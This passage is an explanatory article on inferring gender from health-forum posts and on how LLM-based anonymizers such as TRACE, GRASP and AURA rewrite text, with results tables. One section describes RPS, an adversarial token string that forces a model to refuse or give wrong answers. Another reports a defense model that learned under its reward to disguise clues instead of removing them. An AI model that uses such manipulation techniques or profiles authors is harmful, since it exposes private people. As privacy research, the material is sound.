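A strict threshold also changes who is in the study. At a minimum of 5, the author of the IUD post becomes "unknown" but the grandfather stays "man", because English words for relatives usually indicate gender and "I" doesn't. Suppose 900 people post about their own health and 100 post about a relative's. If 7 percent of the first group state their gender, as in the posts about Ozempic and similar drugs, 63 of them pass, and if 95 percent of the relatives pass, that adds 95. Relatives would then make up 60 percent of the labeled patients,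 although only a tenth of the posts are about them. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the two groups separately.

### Asking people, or leaving gender out

Asking people directly is better where it is possible. A survey can offer "nonbinary" as an answer, ask separately about anatomy and establish who the patient is. It doesn't have to reach everyone if the study only needs the share of women on a forum. For a random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, the 95 percent margin of error is about

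1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 answers and a share near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That margin covers only chance. If women are more willing than men to answer, the estimated share of women will be too high however many people reply.

If researchers can't reach the people who wrote old posts, they can ask a few hundred current members their gender. The answers would show how often a program mislabels women and men with each illness, which researchers need to know before they correct an estimated share of women or men.

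Some studies don't need data on gender. A good test is to imagine the results without it. A comparison of hormonal and copper IUDs, for example, would lose little.

### How a language model rewrites a post

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced the method that much of the later work builds on. One language model acts as an attacker and another as an editor:

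1. The attacker guesses the author's attributes and explains which words led to each guess.
2. The editor removes those words or makes them more general, and changes as little else as possible.
3. The attacker tries again on the new text, without seeing the old one.
4. The process repeats until the attacker can't infer anything more or reaches a set number of rounds.

In one example, adapted from a real comment, the first round of edits removed direct references to the author's sex, but GPT-4 could still guess it from subtler wording. After the second round changed that wording too, GPT-4 could no longer name a sex with certainty. Across all attributes, three rounds reduced the attacker's accuracy from 66.3 to 45.3 percent.

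The editor may make details more general but may not invent new ones. Under a version of its instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, it may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or just "I", but not to "my wife and I".

That 2026 paper gives the editor more precise guidance, in a system called TRACE. It runs the text through Llama 2 and lists the words to which the model gives the most weight just before it answers a question about the author. The attacker also writes out its reasoning step by step, with a quotation for each step. The editor receives both. The table shows accuracy across eight attributes on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o as the editor:

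| Attacker | Original text | Staab and colleagues' method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Both methods work well, and TRACE adds little when the editor is this capable. It helped more when the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did the editing, reducing GPT-4o's accuracy to 28.4 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for the older method. On real Reddit comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.6 to 30.0 percent, although the percentages suggest that this test had only about 70 labels.

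A language model also rated how well the rewritten texts kept their meaning, stayed readable and avoided made-up content. With GPT-4o, TRACE scored 86.7 out of 100 and the older method 88.3. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores were 80.8 and 91.7, so TRACE's larger privacy gain with that model came with a larger loss in text quality.

An average score can hide a serious loss in a single post. In one of the paper's examples, a self-described "bloke in Montreal" reminisces about James Bond films. In the rewritten post, he is "a person in a city" who liked "famous movies". The defense works, because the attacker's guess changes from "Male" to "Female", but readers can no longer tell which films he liked. A health researcher who used the same model to label authors would misgender him, and "unknown" would be a much better result for that researcher.

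### Making the model refuse

The second half of the system, RPS, leaves the author's words unchanged and adds a string of text that makes a language model refuse to answer. A search program repeatedly swaps random tokens into the string and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", followed by "cannot" or "apologize". Together, TRACE and RPS reduced the accuracy of four open models from around 50 percent to below 5 percent. A variant for models that rarely refuse pushes them toward a wrong answer, such as "Male" for a woman.

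RPS needs access to a model's token probabilities, so the paper didn't use it against GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker can also remove the string that RPS adds. When GPT-4o cleaned the text first, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0 to 33.9 percent, compared with 57.1 percent on undefended text. RPS by itself leaves all the clues in the post, so a person can still see them. The added string is gibberish, which would probably also puzzle people on a health forum.

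### Why gender is hard to hide

Rewriting text reduces a model's accuracy much more for location than for gender, partly because gender is easier to guess by chance. Against Llama 2 13B, TRACE reduced accuracy for location from 73.6 to 6.9 percent, and for gender from 79.3 to 52.8 percent. The result for gender is close to chance, because these tests allow only two genders, while there are thousands of towns to choose from. RPS reduced accuracy for gender to 0, but an attacker who gets only refusals can still guess at random and be right half the time.

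Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model to play both attacker and editor on the user's own device. Users of the other methods often have to send a private draft to an AI company before they can make it safer to post. The table compares GRASP with other methods on gender:

| Method | Text tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, a Microsoft tool that masks names and similar details | single synthetic comments | 88% | 82% |
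| Staab and colleagues' method, with three newer models | single synthetic comments | 88% | 51–62% |
| GRASP, best balance of privacy and meaning | single synthetic comments | 88% | 42% |
| GRASP, most private setting | single synthetic comments | 88% | 25% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | several comments each by real Reddit users | 89% | 73% |

When there are only two possible answers, an attacker's accuracy below 50 percent, such as the 25 percent here, isn't extra privacy. If the attacker named a gender every time, someone who knew about the defense could reverse each answer and be right 75 percent of the time. If it often gave no answer, a coin toss would get half of those cases right. This setting also lost a lot of content, scoring only 0.42 out of 1 for preserved meaning.

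Gender stays easier to guess in Shen and colleagues' test partly because they deliberately keep details that serve the author's purpose. They also combined each author's comments, and one missed clue in any of them can be enough to reveal gender. When they tried Staab and colleagues' method on combined comments from SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit users, gender accuracy was still 76 percent. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh measured 51 to 62 percent on single comments from the same collection. The two teams used different models, so the number of comments may not explain the whole gap, but someone who carefully rewrites today's post and leaves ten years of old ones online has probably gained little.

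### How well people remove clues themselves

In Wang and colleagues' survey of 240 American adults, participants learned which attribute a language model could infer from each text and then tried to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. They succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for ChatGPT when it was given the same information and a simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information, succeeded 24 percent of the time when it replaced the information with placeholders and 12 percent when it used more general words.

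The researchers also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one:

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general words | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The last column overstates how well people do, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures. The comparison between strategies is more useful, although the 71 percent comes from only about 14 rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and the least successful, probably because a paraphrase often keeps the clue.

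One participant tried to hide the sex of a man who had joined a drama club even though most of its members were women. The participant scrambled the sentence until it was hard to read but left in the references to women and stereotypes, and the model still inferred that the author was a man. Generalizing can also fail. After Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the author was married, and its stated explanation was that people who mention family are often at an age when marriage is common.

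As in the guessing task, the comments were synthetic and about strangers, and people might try harder with their own posts.

### What a doctor needs to know

Rewriting the IUD post shows what these methods can cost:

| Original words | Rewritten words | What a reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| "My husband" | "My partner" | nothing medical |
| "My grandad", "he" | "A grandparent", "they" | very little |
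| "my IUD", "the coil" | "a medical device", "it" | the question itself |

The first change is worth making, and it also stops a program from misgendering a man with a husband. But it doesn't hide the author's gender, because the post still contains "my IUD". If the editor changes that to "a medical device", the question becomes whether someone with palpitations should have a medical device taken out. A reader might well think of a pacemaker, and removing a pacemaker is very different from removing an IUD.

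The post about panic attacks and "my menstrual hormones" that Lokala and colleagues printed has the same problem. Changing the phrase to "my hormones" leaves a readable sentence, but a doctor would lose the best clue to why the attacks come once or twice a month, and might think of thyroid hormones instead.

A general score for meaning could easily miss such a loss, since only a word or two has changed. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) uses a more demanding test for medical text. It rewrites questions from the US medical licensing exam and checks whether a language model can still choose the right diagnosis. But it measures privacy by how far the writing style has changed, so it doesn't show whether the patient's gender is hidden. *From Patient Burdens to User Agency* (2025) tested language models on online medical consultations and found a clear trade-off. The small model Qwen3-1.7B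 was best at preserving what a diagnosis requires, scoring 88 to 95 out of 100, but was less precise at removing personal information.

In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) propose a reasonable rule, which is to include a sensitive detail only if the task requires it. A peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in one for computer code. They distinguish *over-disclosure*, which reveals a detail the task doesn't need, from *over-removal*, which deletes one it does. They trained a small model to rewrite questions before a user sends them to a cloud chatbot. In training, the model got the lowest possible reward if any unnecessary sensitive detail remained, and otherwise got a higher reward for keeping more of the necessary details.

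Their medical test set contains 950 exam-style questions with irrelevant personal details added. Each detail is either necessary or unnecessary, so deciding what to remove is easier than in many real posts. The rule would remove the husband from the IUD post but keep the IUD, and a reader could still infer that the author is probably a woman.

People who need medical answers are therefore better off hiding who they are than hiding their gender. This post loses nothing by leaving out a town, an employer and an exact age. Asking from a new account also makes it harder to connect the question to older posts.

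### A defense that works today may fail tomorrow

A rewritten post has to withstand whichever model someone uses on it, not just the one its author tested. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this with 53 interviews in which people had described working with AI. An agent with web search had already identified each speaker, or narrowed the search to a few people. The researchers rewrote the interviews in several ways and had three models try to identify the speakers again:

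| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4 mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which replaces names and similar details | 26 | 40 | 27 | 96% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66% |
| AURA, the researchers' own system | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72% |

Presidio protected about half the speakers from identification by GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.4 mini identified three quarters of the speakers, so testing against GPT-5.1 alone would overstate the protection. AURA did better, partly because it first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the particular speaker, beyond a fixed list such as age and location. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that protection is difficult to make "future-proof".

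The way developers train a defense can make this problem worse. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model only for making its training attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacker recovered some of them. On their harder test set, the stronger attacker was right 43.0 percent of the time against this version and 37.7 percent against the final version, whose training also penalized confident wrong guesses. Part of that gap may be because the disguising version also changed the texts less.

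Posts also stay online for years. Someone can save a post written in 2026 and run a better model on it in 2030, when its author may have forgotten it.

### What platforms and researchers can do

Platforms can warn people before they post, when editing still helps. Wang and colleagues suggest a tool that points out the revealing words and either rewrites them or lets the author decide. Letting the author decide is much safer on a health forum, because the author knows that the post needs to mention the IUD but not the husband. The tool should run on the author's device so that the draft stays private. GRASP's small model can produce a rewrite in under a second, though a full round of guessing and rewriting takes about 14 seconds.

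Platforms can also limit bulk downloads and allow gender inference only for approved studies. These limits would make it harder to profile a whole forum, but they wouldn't stop a suspicious partner from copying one person's posts into a chatbot. AI companies can't easily block such requests, since asking a model to guess an author's age or gender looks harmless.

Researchers can start by collecting less. A study that needs only the patient's gender doesn't need to record the author's. The evidence column is useful for checking labels, but researchers should delete it before they share the data, because anyone can paste a quotation from it into a search engine and find the original post.

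Publishing only group totals protects people better than publishing individual labels, provided the groups are large enough. If a study reports that 12 members of a support group had palpitations and that 11 of them were women, anyone who knows that the group has only one man learns that he had palpitations. Two totals that are harmless separately can also reveal a person when compared, for example if the count rises from 12 to 13 in the week a new member joins. A minimum group size, such as 10, prevents the first problem but not the second, so researchers also need to check new tables against earlier ones.

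Li and colleagues advise anyone who releases anonymized text to test it against several attackers and tell participants about the remaining risk. Researchers who use inferred gender should also publish how often the program is wrong or returns "unknown" for women, men and nonbinary people. They should report these rates separately for posts about the author and posts about someone else and, where the data allow, for people with same-sex partners.
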